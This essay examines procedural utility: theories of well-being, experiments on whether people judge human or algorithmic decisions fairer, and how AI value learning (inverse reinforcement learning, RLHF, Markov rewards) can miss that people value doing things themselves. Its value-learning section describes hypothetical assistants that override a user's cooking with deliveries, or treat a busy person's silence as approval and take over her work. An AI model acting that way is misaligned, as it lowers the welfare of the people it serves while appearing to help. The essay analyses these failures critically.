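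Sen would call the fair draw an agency achievement, meaning success in whatever a person sets out to do. Personal well-being is narrower. Someone who gives her life for a cause may achieve a great deal as an agent without a corresponding gain in well-being. Sen describes well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can subsume the other, in the abstract of his Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*.

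Sen also distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Ruth acted from sympathy if she would have felt so miserable about the rigged draw that giving up the holiday left her better off overall, and from commitment if she gave it up even though this left her worse off. She would make the same choice in both cases, which is why Sen complains that economists who define utility by choice confuse choosing with benefiting. People who pay to keep control in experiments, or who give a stranger a veto over how to divide $10, may likewise be acting partly on principle.

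Sen accepts that people suffer when they fail to get what they want, but he denies that the strength of the desire shows how much they are harmed. A campaigner might be willing to give up her life savings to stop the government from rigging an election. If the government rigs it, she will be bitterly disappointed, but this may be much less bad for her than losing her savings would have been.

Ruth's case is a problem for desire theories. If every desire counts, she is better off whenever she gets what she most wants, and it is hard to see how anyone could knowingly sacrifice her own good. The obvious solution is to count only desires about one's own life. This would exclude a wish for fair elections in a country one never visits, and would probably include Omar's wish to take part in a decision about his own town. But it doesn't clearly settle Ruth's case, because her wish is partly about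 her own conduct and partly about fairness to her colleagues. Fumagalli notes that defenders of informed preferences can take different positions on such examples. That is reasonable, but it means we can't determine from the theory alone which preferences about process count toward someone's welfare.

### What people are owed

Suppose a judge sentences a guilty man without letting him speak. The sentence is right, and the man is glad to get home early. Many people would say that the judge still wronged him, because everyone is owed a hearing. They might also say that citizens are owed a vote whether or not they enjoy voting.

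In *Rule Over None II*, the philosopher Niko Kolodny (2014) defends democracy on the basis of social equality, the idea that nobody should be another person's inferior. He denies that the case for democracy is that it gives people what they want, makes them autonomous or lets them take part in valuable civic activities. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) compares social equality with the republican ideal of non-domination, which Kolodny wants to replace with it. Republicans in this philosophical sense object to anyone having unchecked power over others, even if that person never uses it.

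The two ideals give different reasons for objecting to the shredded ballot. For a republican, if the clerk could have destroyed any ballot he liked, he had as much power over Nina as over Omar, and it would have been wrong to leave him with that power even if he had shredded nothing. Kolodny would presumably object that Omar had less say than his fellow citizens. Neither objection depends on whether the voters are content or whether their lives went worse.

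Something can be owed to a person without being good for him. If you borrow £10 from a billionaire, you owe him the money, though getting it back will make him no better off. Similarly, a fair trial can be extremely important without being part of the defendant's well-being.

Welfarists, who think that only well-being ultimately matters, might object that if the clerk did wrong, someone must be worse off, and Omar is the obvious person. But they can also explain why the clerk did wrong by pointing out that everybody benefits from secure elections. Shredding ballots makes elections less reliable, even if it happens to do no harm this time. So even a welfarist doesn't have to conclude that having his vote counted is part of Omar's well-being.

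If people are owed a vote, the case for democracy doesn't depend on happiness surveys. The evidence that direct democracy makes the Swiss more satisfied is weak, but that is no reason to take away anyone's vote. The importance of the right to vote is also not evidence that voters get procedural utility from it.

### Measuring welfare by choices or happiness

Governments have to decide how to run courts even though philosophers disagree about what well-being is. They usually judge well-being by what people choose or, more recently, by how happy people say they are. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects to treating either measure as well-being itself.

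Hausman and Michael McPherson argued in 2009 that people sometimes prefer what is bad for them because they mistakenly think it is good. They also denied that preferring one thing to another makes it better for a person, however strict the conditions her preferences must meet. But they thought preferences can be evidence of welfare if people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do so.

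Fumagalli replies that requiring preferences to be accurately informed and reasonably consistent excludes many of the bad cases, and that satisfying the remaining preferences can plausibly constitute welfare. He also doubts that Hausman can avoid choosing a theory, because checking whether preferences are good evidence of welfare is hard without some view of what welfare is. Sarch likewise thinks that Hausman and McPherson have yet to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough. Hausman answers that we need only know that things like health and happiness generally contribute to welfare. That may be enough for most medical decisions, but as Fumagalli says, it doesn't help where theories disagree, and they disagree about Omar's ballot.

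Preferences about process seem fairly weak evidence of what is good for a person by Hausman and McPherson's standard. Ruth was not trying to benefit herself when she reported the rigged draw. People can also be poor judges of whether they will like having to decide. By contrast, someone choosing between two flats is more likely to be thinking of her own good, and she can visit both first.

Hausman (2010), in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, thinks economists are better off measuring welfare by preferences than by happiness, because the notion of happiness is too ambiguous and the objections to identifying it with welfare are too serious. One notion he criticizes is "objective happiness", which Kahneman and others define as the sum of momentary pleasures. The ambiguity matters for research on process, because a court hearing can lower a person's momentary pleasure and still raise her satisfaction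 with life.

Defenders of happiness measures can point out that choices are sometimes no evidence of experience, as with the amnesiac and his two toasters. They could also adopt Hausman's strategy and treat reported happiness as evidence of welfare, not as welfare itself. He can hardly object in principle, since he accepts that happiness generally contributes to welfare.

People's choices and their happiness together are better evidence that a process is good for them than either is alone. People who choose a process may be acting on principle, and people who are happier under it may be happier because of their language or temperament. Neither explanation is enough when the same people choose a process and are happier after getting it. The experiments on control rarely measured how participants felt afterwards, and respondents to the Swiss surveys could not choose their political rights.

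### Counting a process twice

Suppose a court is considering whether to give every litigant a hearing instead of deciding cases from the documents. The verdicts would be the same, and each hearing would cost £40. Researchers find that litigants are more satisfied after a hearing and value the improvement at £25 per litigant. They also find that litigants would pay £30 for a hearing, on average. If litigants would pay this mainly because they expect to feel better, the two figures largely measure the same benefit. Adding them to get £55 would count much of that benefit twice and make the hearings seem worthwhile, even though each figure is less than £40.

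Whether the hearing has any benefit beyond the £25 depends on the theory of well-being. Sen suggests testing whether something is valuable in its own right by asking whether more of it makes a person's life better when everything else stays the same. For a hedonist, "everything else" includes the litigant's feelings, so a hearing fails the test and the £25 is the whole benefit. Someone who counts being heard as a good in itself can add a further amount, but only for what it is worth apart from how it feels, which the £30 does not measure.

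*Evolution and Theoretical Implications of the Utility Concept* proposes a sum with four parts:

*total utility = material benefit of the outcome + pleasure from the outcome + pleasure from the procedure + pleasure from communication*

We can divide up a total in this way without double counting. If a hearing raises someone's satisfaction from 7 to 7.3, we can attribute the extra 0.3 to the procedure, as long as we don't then add it to the 7.3. But the last two parts overlap. A conversation with the judge is both a procedure and communication, so its pleasure could easily be counted under both. The first two raise a different problem. A hedonist would say a cure is good for a patient only because of how it affects her feelings, so counting both the cure and the pleasure of recovery counts the same benefit twice. Adding the two makes sense only if material benefits are also good for people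 in themselves.

A benefit to one person can also be counted twice when other people value it. Suppose 10,000 taxpayers would each pay £1 for hearings because they care about the litigants. If the court adds this £10,000 to what the litigants gain, it counts the litigants' benefit again through the taxpayers' concern for them. Some taxpayers may feel better when litigants get a hearing, which is sympathy in Sen's sense and a separate benefit. But others may be acting from commitment and gain nothing, and a taxpayer's willingness to pay £1 doesn't show which motive they have.

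### Contentment based on resignation or error

Satisfaction is also a doubtful guide when people have got used to having very little. Sen doesn't believe that someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill is doing well just because religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made them content. Desires have a similar problem, because people without hope may not dare to want much. Employees whom nobody has ever consulted may therefore neither ask for a say nor complain about the lack of one. Researchers who surveyed them alongside employees who do have a say might find little difference and conclude that consultation hardly matters.

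Satisfaction can also fall while a process gets better. Sen shows this for baskets of goods, and the same reasoning applies to political rights. Suppose the people of a town would rate their lives at 8 without referendums and 9 with them. Ten years later their expectations have risen, and they would give ratings of 5 without referendums and 6 with them. If the town introduced referendums between the two dates, average satisfaction fell from 8 to 6, although at both dates people would be better off with referendums than without them. Someone who compared only these two averages might conclude that the referendums had made people less satisfied.

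Hedonists have no reason to discount the contentment of people who have adapted, because on their view people who feel good are well off. On other theories, contentment doesn't make up for everything these people lack. Sen's alternative is to ask people how they judge their lives rather than how happy they are. An employee may still value having a say, for example, even though she has learnt to be happy without it. Declining to measure her welfare by her happiness isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't override her judgement. But people can adapt their values as well as their feelings, and then their judgements won't reveal what they have lost.

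False beliefs can affect a preference or only the satisfaction that follows. A worker may want a works council because she thinks it will set her pay, when it can only give advice. If she would lose interest on learning the truth, her preference was not properly informed, and a theory like Fumagalli's could exclude it. Omar's preference may be well informed, since he knows what it means to take part in a referendum and is mistaken only about whether he did. Requiring informed preferences therefore doesn't correct for his mistake, but a desire theorist can say that he didn't get what he wanted.

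Learning that the clerk had treated him with contempt would itself hurt him, so his unhappiness on hearing the truth would not be a clear measure of any earlier loss. A hedonist would say that the harm began only when he heard it.

Omar's contentment also matters, even though it rests on a mistake. Happiness is good for people on most theories, and Sen objects only to treating it as the sole good. Suppose that Nina and Omar each rate their lives at 8, and that having one's vote counted is worth 1 point on some objective list. Nina's well-being is then 9 and Omar's is 8. If we also took a point off Omar's score for his false belief, the gap would be 2 points, and we would have penalized him twice for the same missing vote.

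## Does it matter to people whether a person or a machine decides?

In most of the studies so far, the judge, manager or official was a person. Software now makes or prepares many of the same decisions. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite a survey in which the share of American organisations using AI for personnel tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

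According to the group-value model, a hearing benefits people because it shows that others respect them. If so, they should lose some of that benefit when a machine takes over, even if it reaches the same decisions. If they care only about getting the right decision, an equally accurate machine should do just as well. Researchers have tested this by describing the same decision to different people and changing only who or what made it.

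### The same verdict from a judge and an algorithm

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reported two experiments from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In the first, 1,710 Americans each read about one case, decided by either a human or an algorithm. In the three cases, John Smith was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, was denied bail on a drugs charge, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The descriptions presented both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. In the bail case, for example, each could predict whether John would flee or reoffend "to a very high degree of accuracy".

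Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. In the second experiment, which used only the bail case and had 5,086 participants, the gap was 0.58. In the first experiment, the gap was larger for sentencing (0.56) than for deciding whether a camera lens has a smudge on it (0.35), but the difference could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that people want a human more when a decision involves blame.

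The researchers also asked participants how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to make his case. They estimate that beliefs about accuracy explain 29% of the gap in the bail case, thoroughness 27%, understanding of John's perspective 12%, and his ability to make his case only 2%. Participants apparently doubted that the algorithm was as good at the job, although the description gave them no reason to. Much of the gap may therefore reflect concern about results. But these percentages rest on strong assumptions, and someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge might rate it low on everything, including accuracy.

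More recently, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, showed 264 people a legal decision and told them it came from a human, an AI system or the two together. Participants rated the AI judge's decision as less procedurally fair than the human judge's. They also rated it lower on "interactional" fairness, which concerns how a decision-maker treats people and is probably the closest of these measures to dignity. They viewed the joint decision much like the human one.

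### Hearings and reasons

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also varied the procedure. In some versions John had a hearing, which meant speaking to a computer if an algorithm was deciding. In some, the decision-maker used a flowchart that anyone could retrace. Each feature raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points, and neither clearly helped the human more than the algorithm. Participants therefore rated an algorithm with both features about as fair as a human judge with neither, which the researchers call "algorithmic offsetting". If a court gave its human judges the same features, people would still rate them as fairer than the algorithm.

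It is a little surprising that a hearing before an algorithm helped at all, since an algorithm doesn't respect anybody. Participants may have given the court credit for offering a hearing, or thought of the computer as a person. But they were also told that a hearing let the algorithm assess John's credibility and emotions, so they may have expected a better-informed decision.

Explaining a decision can help more when a machine made it than when a person did. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) had 4,250 Germans read three official letters rejecting an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place, and a student's application for a master's degree. Some participants read letters signed by an official, while others read letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

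The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. Some gave none, while others mentioned only the "applicable regulations" or stated the general rule. The most detailed letters applied the rule to the mother's case, telling her either that the centres she had chosen were full or that she could have had a place if she had considered centres farther away.

When decisions came with no reasons or only general ones, participants rated automated decisions more than 0.47 points lower than human ones on a seven-point scale. With individual reasons, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. It almost disappeared for the student but remained between 0.26 and 0.36 for the mother. Explaining the cause of the refusal raised ratings by about 1.2 points for automated decisions and 0.8 for human ones, so a good explanation affected ratings more than whether a person or a machine decided.

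An explanation can help the mother decide where to apply next, but that can't be the only reason it made the refusal seem fairer. The letter about centres farther away was more useful to her, yet participants rated it less fair than the one that only explained that her chosen centres were full. The explanation may have persuaded them that the refusal was correct. Henning and Langenbach averaged participants' ratings of the decision and of how the authority treated the applicant. These two ratings were so closely correlated (0.88) that participants seem hardly to have distinguished the result from the procedure.

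### A human who barely looks

Many courts and agencies would keep a human in charge and use an algorithm only for advice. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with decisions by a human alone and by an algorithm alone in two experiments with 7,651 participants. The fairness gap disappeared overall when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, even when the human scrutinized it only minimally.

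If people valued the review because it might catch the algorithm's mistakes, a cursory one should have reassured them less. They may value having a person responsible for the decision, however little that person does. Or they may have seen that a human was involved and thought no further, which is easy to do when somebody else's liberty is at stake. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. This is more worrying than the sham consultations discussed earlier. People resent those when they discover the truth, but these participants were reassured even though they knew how little the reviewer did.

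### What job applicants choose

The participants in these studies judged decisions about other people. Wang and colleagues instead asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would prefer to face themselves, eight times with different pairs. The systems varied at random in who decided, what safeguards they offered, and what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one raised the chance that a job seeker chose a system.

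| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides (compared with AI alone) | 28.7 |
| AI screens first, human decides (compared with AI alone) | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Human assessment from the start, on request | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent audit for bias | 6.8 |
| Error rate of 10% instead of 30% | 28.5 |

A human role was worth about as much to applicants as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds.

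The experiment also tests whether applicants want an appeal only to correct mistakes. Suppose they do, and expect appeals to reverse half of all wrongful rejections. An appeal then lowers a 30% error rate by 15 points but a 10% rate by only 5. According to the last row of the table, each point of error lowers the chance that applicants choose a system by about 1.4 points, so an appeal should raise that chance by about 14 points more in the system with more errors. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect of an appeal, and their estimate rules out a difference of more than about 3 points in either direction. Applicants also did not value an audit or a human assessment on request more when errors were more common.

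The result for human involvement is even harder to explain by accuracy. At an error rate of 10%, human involvement was still worth 28.5 points, as much as lowering the error rate by 20 points, even though removing every error would have lowered it by only 10. This comparison is rough, since Wang and colleagues caution against reading their estimates as exchange rates. Applicants may also have doubted that a system described so simply was wrong only 10% of the time.

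These results are consistent with applicants valuing a procedure for its own sake, but they could also mean that applicants did not think it through. Someone who thinks appeals are good, without working out how often she would need one, would show the same preference at every error rate. Applicants only slightly preferred a human who saw all the applications to one who saw only those the AI had passed, and this preference did not grow with the error rate either, even though only the first human could accept someone the AI would have rejected. Wang and colleagues add that applicants may trust appeals less when a system makes many errors, which would hide any extra value that appeals have there.

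The safeguards in this experiment also involved no expense or delay. A real applicant might have to wait three weeks for a human assessment, and some would then choose the machine.

### When people prefer the machine

In 1977, the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated that the law might seem more impartial if computers took over large parts of it, because many people believe that judges can't escape their prejudices. Henning and Langenbach cite studies from 2020 and 2021 in which people preferred automated decisions in traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement. Their own participants, however, thought human decisions on university admissions were fairer unless the decision letter gave individual reasons. The preference evidently depends on more than the kind of decision.

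The court experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues don't straightforwardly support the idea that algorithms appeal to people because they seem impartial, which would make people who distrust human judges the most open to them. White and conservative participants thought an algorithm reviewed by a judge was as fair as a judge alone. Black liberals thought review made the algorithm fairer, but still less fair than a judge alone. They may suspect that the algorithm has learned from biased past decisions and that a judge will not correct it.

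### Keeping a decision that AI would make better

People also choose whether to hand decisions over to AI. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants in a negotiation could choose from several kinds of AI help, including an adviser and a delegate with full authority to act for them. Only 19% preferred the delegate, although it produced the largest gains, while 44% preferred the adviser.

Some people who chose the adviser explained that they kept "full control", while some who rejected AI help altogether wrote that they didn't trust "AI bots". Either a taste for control or distrust could lead someone to turn down the delegate. The paper favours control as the explanation and connects it with Deci and Ryan's need for autonomy, but this interpretation came after the results. A participant who did not know that the delegate would do better might also have chosen the adviser expecting to earn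 more.

Researchers can separate distrust of machines from a desire for control by also offering people a human delegate. People who distrust machines should be more willing to delegate to a person, while those who want to keep control should be reluctant to delegate to either. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, made this comparison in two laboratory experiments with real money, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

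This is probably the clearest evidence that distrust of machines is not the main obstacle. It also fits the earlier finding by Freundt and colleagues that people pay less to stop a coin toss from deciding for them than to stop another person from doing so, since a machine, like a coin, may not count as another person. Overconfidence could still explain some of the reluctance, because a participant might doubt that either delegate would decide better than she would.

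Applicants in the hiring study, by contrast, strongly preferred a human, but they had no decision to give up. The employer would judge them in any case, and being judged by a person may at least show that someone took them seriously. A manager who delegates a forecast gives up her own authority, and may feel that she keeps more of it by using a tool than by deferring to a colleague.

### A little control goes a long way

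Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts. In their first experiment, 288 people forecast the percentile ranks of 20 students on a mathematics test and earned up to $5 for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. Those who could adjust the forecasts earned more as a result.

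A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

An adjustment of 2 percentiles does little to correct a model that is off by 17.5 percentiles, so people can't have wanted it mainly for accuracy. Those who were allowed to adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles changed them by only 1.3 on average. They seem to have wanted some part in the forecast, and a very small part was enough. In a supplementary study, people were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so the effect is not limited to algorithms.

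Distrust of algorithms also matters. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, most people were happy to use an algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. They then avoided it, even if they had watched it outperform a human. Dietvorst and colleagues think people can't tolerate a method that is certain to err, and that the chance to intervene makes the errors seem avoidable. If they are right, people value that chance because they hope to improve the forecast, although a change of 2 percentiles could improve it only slightly.

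*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay for an AI agent, but among those willing to pay, people with more trust did not offer significantly more. People may need some trust in AI before they will pay for it, and then decide how much to pay based on the task. The median was $8.99 a month for help at work and $2 a month for mental health and emotional support. Schaap, who studied how people trade control against the benefits of delegating, similarly concludes that their preferences depend on the context rather than on a general aversion to algorithms.

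### Getting used to capable AI

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia expected the fairness gap to shrink, and perhaps reverse, once algorithms proved more accurate than judges. If people object to robot judges mainly because they think them inaccurate, greater accuracy should reduce their objections. AI has improved greatly since those experiments, yet Demir and colleagues still found a gap, and the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' 2026 study still wanted a human to decide. These studies used different questions and samples, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

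Wang and colleagues found little sign that the preference for a human varied with age or with having been evaluated by an AI before. This suggests that familiarity does not quickly make people comfortable with automated hiring. But someone who has been through one screening program, and perhaps been rejected by it, is in a different position from someone who has relied on good AI for ten years.

Experience can also make people more or less willing to use an algorithm. Seeing it err puts them off, but in a third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had been free to adjust the model's forecasts were more likely to choose it again, even after learning how they had performed. Whether people come to accept AI may therefore depend on how much say they have while getting used to it.

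None of these studies measured lasting well-being or followed people long enough to do so. The closest evidence comes from the third experiment, in which people were more satisfied with the forecasting process when they could adjust the model, but they rated their satisfaction only minutes after a short online task. Ratings of fairness and choices between imaginary hiring systems are even weaker evidence of how someone's life is going. A job seeker might resent one automated rejection and forget it within days, but after fifty she might begin to feel that nobody will ever look at her application.

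Behaviour is not a reliable sign of acceptance either. Wang and colleagues found that job seekers were more willing to apply to employers who use AI in hiring than to regard the practice as legitimate. People who need work have limited choice about who or what reads their applications. If they complain less in ten years, it could mean that they trust the machines more or that they no longer expect a person to listen.

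## Can an AI system learn that people value a process?

Wang and colleagues described each hiring system's procedure to job seekers and let them choose. An AI assistant rarely gets such clear evidence. It usually has to infer what people want from what they buy, which replies they rate highly and what they ask it to change. Researchers call this value learning. If the evidence covers only results, an assistant can learn what people like to have without learning which activities they enjoy.

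Most value learning produces a reward function, a rule that scores what happens. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries different actions and gradually shifts towards those that score higher. Programmers can write the rule for chess themselves, because all that matters is who wins. A rule for a household robot is much harder to write, since somebody would have to decide how many points the robot should lose for scuffing a wall. Value learning avoids this by working out the scores from evidence about people.

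### Learning from behaviour and from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour. A program observes what a person does and searches for a reward function that would make those actions sensible. If a driver always slows down near schools, a function that penalises speed near schools explains this better than one that rewards only arriving early. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the assumption behind the method, which is that people approximately maximise a sum of rewards over time:

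*U = R(state₁, action₁) + R(state₂, action₂) + … + R(state_T, action_T)*

Nobody always picks the best option, so the usual model of choice, called Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes but makes worse ones less likely. In this model, the probability that a person chooses an option *c* is proportional to exp(*β* × *U(c)*), where *β* measures how reliably she chooses what is best for her. If *β* is zero, she chooses at random.

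The program has a record of a person's actions and of whichever features of the situation its designers included, but no direct evidence of what she believed or why she acted.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots, starts from comparisons. People look at two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and pick the better one. A separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. If the two outputs have scores *r_A* and *r_B*, the predicted probability that someone prefers *A* is

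*P = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))*

The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the scores, so comparisons can miss what people lose by not doing a task themselves. Suppose a student asks for help with an essay and loses 5 units of satisfaction if she gets a finished one, because she would have liked to write it. Two finished essays worth 10 and 8 on their merits are then worth only 5 and 3 to her. The difference is still 2, so the predicted choice is the same, and the loss would not appear in the data however many pairs of finished essays people compared.

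A student's preference for writing the essay themselves could appear in these comparisons if one of the outputs were a list of questions to get them started. But the person comparing the outputs is usually an annotator, not the student. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators typically judge how well a response meets some standard, such as following the instructions, rather than what they would want as users. An annotator can prefer the finished essay without giving up the experience of writing it.

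### The cook and the free delivery

Leila cooks dinner most evenings, and her cooking has a quality of 6. An app offers her a free delivered meal of quality 8, but she cooks anyway.

A program that scores only the meal, with *U = q*, explains this poorly. With *β* = 1, it gives Leila a 12% chance of cooking on any evening, and about a one in 1.7 billion chance of cooking ten evenings in a row. The chance of ten in a row would be one in 1,024 if she chose at random, and 28% if she preferred worse food (*U = −q*). A program that could choose between these explanations would infer that she prefers worse food. If its designers had ruled that out, it would have to treat her cooking as a mistake.

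Now let *a* be the value to her of having cooked the meal herself. Cooking is then worth 6 + *a*, and the delivered meal is still worth 8. If she chose what was better for her, then

*6 + a ≥ 8, so a ≥ 2*

The choice that looked like an error is now evidence of how much she values cooking.

An assistant trained on the first model could easily make her worse off. Say *a* is 3, so an evening of cooking is worth 9 to her. The assistant treats her cooking as a mistake and orders the delivered meal every day. Its score rises from 6 to 8, while her utility falls from 9 to 8. If it had inferred that she likes bad food, it might have ordered a meal of quality 4, and her utility would have fallen by 5. She would soon complain about that meal, but she might accept the better one for much longer. If the app asked her to rate the food, she would truthfully say it was better than her own.

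The assistant's actions also affect what it learns next. When dinner is already on the doorstep, Leila will probably eat it rather than waste it, and the record will show that she accepts deliveries.

A small experiment suggests that help can have this kind of drawback. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) compared levels of automation with 24 participants and found that more automation weakened people's sense that they controlled what happened. It also reports that performance could be close to the best possible while people kept that sense. The paper gives an instrumental reason to protect it, which is that people who lose it may misuse or abandon the robot. The claim that losing it also makes people worse off is an inference.

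### Enjoyment, habit or distrust?

Leila's choice shows that *a* is at least 2 only if she was comparing the two evenings. She might not believe the delivered food is any good, or she might cook without thinking about it. An AI system can distinguish these explanations by observing more of her choices.

| Other explanation | Further choice | What she would do if it were true |
|---|---|---|
| She likes worse food | Two delivered meals, of quality 6 and 8 | Take the 6 |
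| She misjudges the delivered meal | The same offer after she has eaten it several times | Accept it |
| She distrusts the delivery firm | An equally good meal from a firm she trusts | Accept it |
| She cooks out of habit | Delivery by default, which she can easily cancel | Let it come |
| She likes her own recipe | The same dish, cooked equally well by someone else | Accept it |

If she values the cooking itself, she should take the better of the two delivered meals and otherwise keep cooking. No single test is perfect, since someone who loves cooking might forget to cancel a delivery. But she is unlikely to pass all the tests for unrelated reasons.

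Varying the quality of the delivered meal then shows how large *a* is. If she turns down an 8 but accepts a 9, *a* is between 2 and 3. In practice, her choices will be less consistent. Suppose she cooks on 88% of evenings when the delivered meal is an 8. In the Boltzmann model, this means that *β* × (*a* − 2) = 2, so *a* could be 4 with *β* = 1, or 3 with *β* = 2. Her choices between delivered meals would also help to tell these possibilities apart, because they show how reliably she picks the better option when cooking isn't involved.

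These tests don't show what she values about cooking. If she would rather have the delivery than cook while the assistant dictates every step, she probably cares about making the decisions as well as being busy. Hume's hunter suggests also testing whether she would cook a dinner that nobody was going to eat. If *a* is added to the quality of the meal, she should still get at least 2 units from cooking it, but Hume would expect her to lose interest. An assistant that learned *a* from ordinary dinners could therefore be badly wrong about when she wants to cook.

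More data won't remove the need for assumptions. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that even favouring simple explanations does not separate people's preferences from their errors. A woman who wants good evenings and chooses well behaves exactly like one who wants bad evenings and always chooses the opposite of what she wants. Nobody believes the second explanation, but her choices alone can't rule it out.

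Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A program could then give more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. This should help with decisions such as leaving a job to become self-employed. It helps less with choosing what to have for dinner, because habit is a sensible way to avoid thinking about the same question every day.

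*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion and reports recovering the values behind people's choices in considerable detail. But it studied social preferences in games, where the experimenters set the payoffs and know what each option would give every player, whereas a household assistant may not even know what Leila's options were.

People's behaviour around AI systems is similarly ambiguous. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), which studied people sharing creative work with an AI agent, warns that someone may stop intervening because they have more urgent things to do, rather than because they approve of how the agent is working. An agent that treated a lack of intervention as approval would take over more and more of the work from busy people.

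It is often easier to ask people directly. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks, ranging from finding recipes to managing money. Each person considered nine of the tasks and rated how much of each they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). They also rated their trust in the AI and how worried they were that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling.

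People who trusted the AI one point more wanted about 0.47 points more automation. Among people with equal trust, those who were one point more worried about fulfilment wanted about 0.08 points less. The second relation is weak, but it suggests that worry about fulfilment is not just a form of distrust. The questionnaire also listed enjoying the task as a reason to refuse automation, separately from fear of mistakes.

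The paper connects these results with research on intrinsic motivation and says that people may lose some of a task's value when they delegate it, even if the AI does it well. This is very close to procedural utility in Frey and Stutzer's broader sense, although treating the two as the same is an inference. The participants were predicting how they would feel, and in many cases no AI had ever done the task for them.

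### When the past matters

A program may have good evidence about process but no way to represent it in its reward function. If the function scores only the state of the table at dinner time, a home-cooked meal and a delivered one of the same quality get the same score. If it also scores actions, it can give points for cooking. Leila's *a* therefore fits the standard framework, where rewards are "Markov", meaning they depend on the current state and action but not on anything earlier.

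Other preferences don't fit so easily. Suppose dinner has two steps, making the sauce and making the pasta. Leila is happy to do both, or to put her feet up while a kitchen robot does both, but she hates it when one of them starts and the other takes over. Let *L₁* and *L₂* be the rewards when Leila does the first and second steps, and *M₁* and *M₂* the rewards when the machine does them. The four possible evenings then have these scores:

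- Leila does both: *L₁ + L₂*
- The machine does both: *M₁ + M₂*
- Leila starts and the machine finishes: *L₁ + M₂*
- The machine starts and Leila finishes: *M₁ + L₂*

The scores of the two good evenings add up to *L₁ + L₂ + M₁ + M₂*, and so do those of the two bad ones. No choice of numbers can therefore make each good evening score higher than each bad one, because the good pair would then have the larger total.

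Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a general result of this kind in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered three ways to specify what an agent should do: naming the acceptable ways of behaving, ranking ways of behaving, and ranking whole sequences of states and actions. For each, they showed that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward function works. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In another, it has to take a different action in each of two states. A rule that two people take turns has the same form, so the limitation can also affect fair procedures, although applying the result to them is an inference.

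Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable behaviour in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. Sets that contained very different kinds of behaviour were especially hard to express. The researchers also devised an efficient method that finds a suitable function if there is one and otherwise reports that none exists. The method requires a full description of the environment, and a function that works in one environment may fail in another.

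Designers can avoid the problem by adding a record of the past to the state. If the state at the pasta stage includes who made the sauce, the reward function can give one point when the same cook continues and none when the cook changes. Both good evenings then score 1 and both bad ones score 0. The theorem concerns what a reward function can express with a particular description of the world, and a fuller description lets it express more. Sen's comprehensive outcomes include the history of a result for much the same reason.

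Including history in the state can make the number of states grow very quickly. With two possibilities each evening, a 30-day month has more than a billion possible histories (2³⁰), so a program would almost never observe the same one twice. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to try to learn rewards on unrestricted histories. Recording only who started tonight's dinner, by contrast, at most doubles the number of states. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend compact methods like this, including "reward machines", which keep track of the stage a task has reached. But the designer has to know which part of the past matters, or find a way for the program to learn it.

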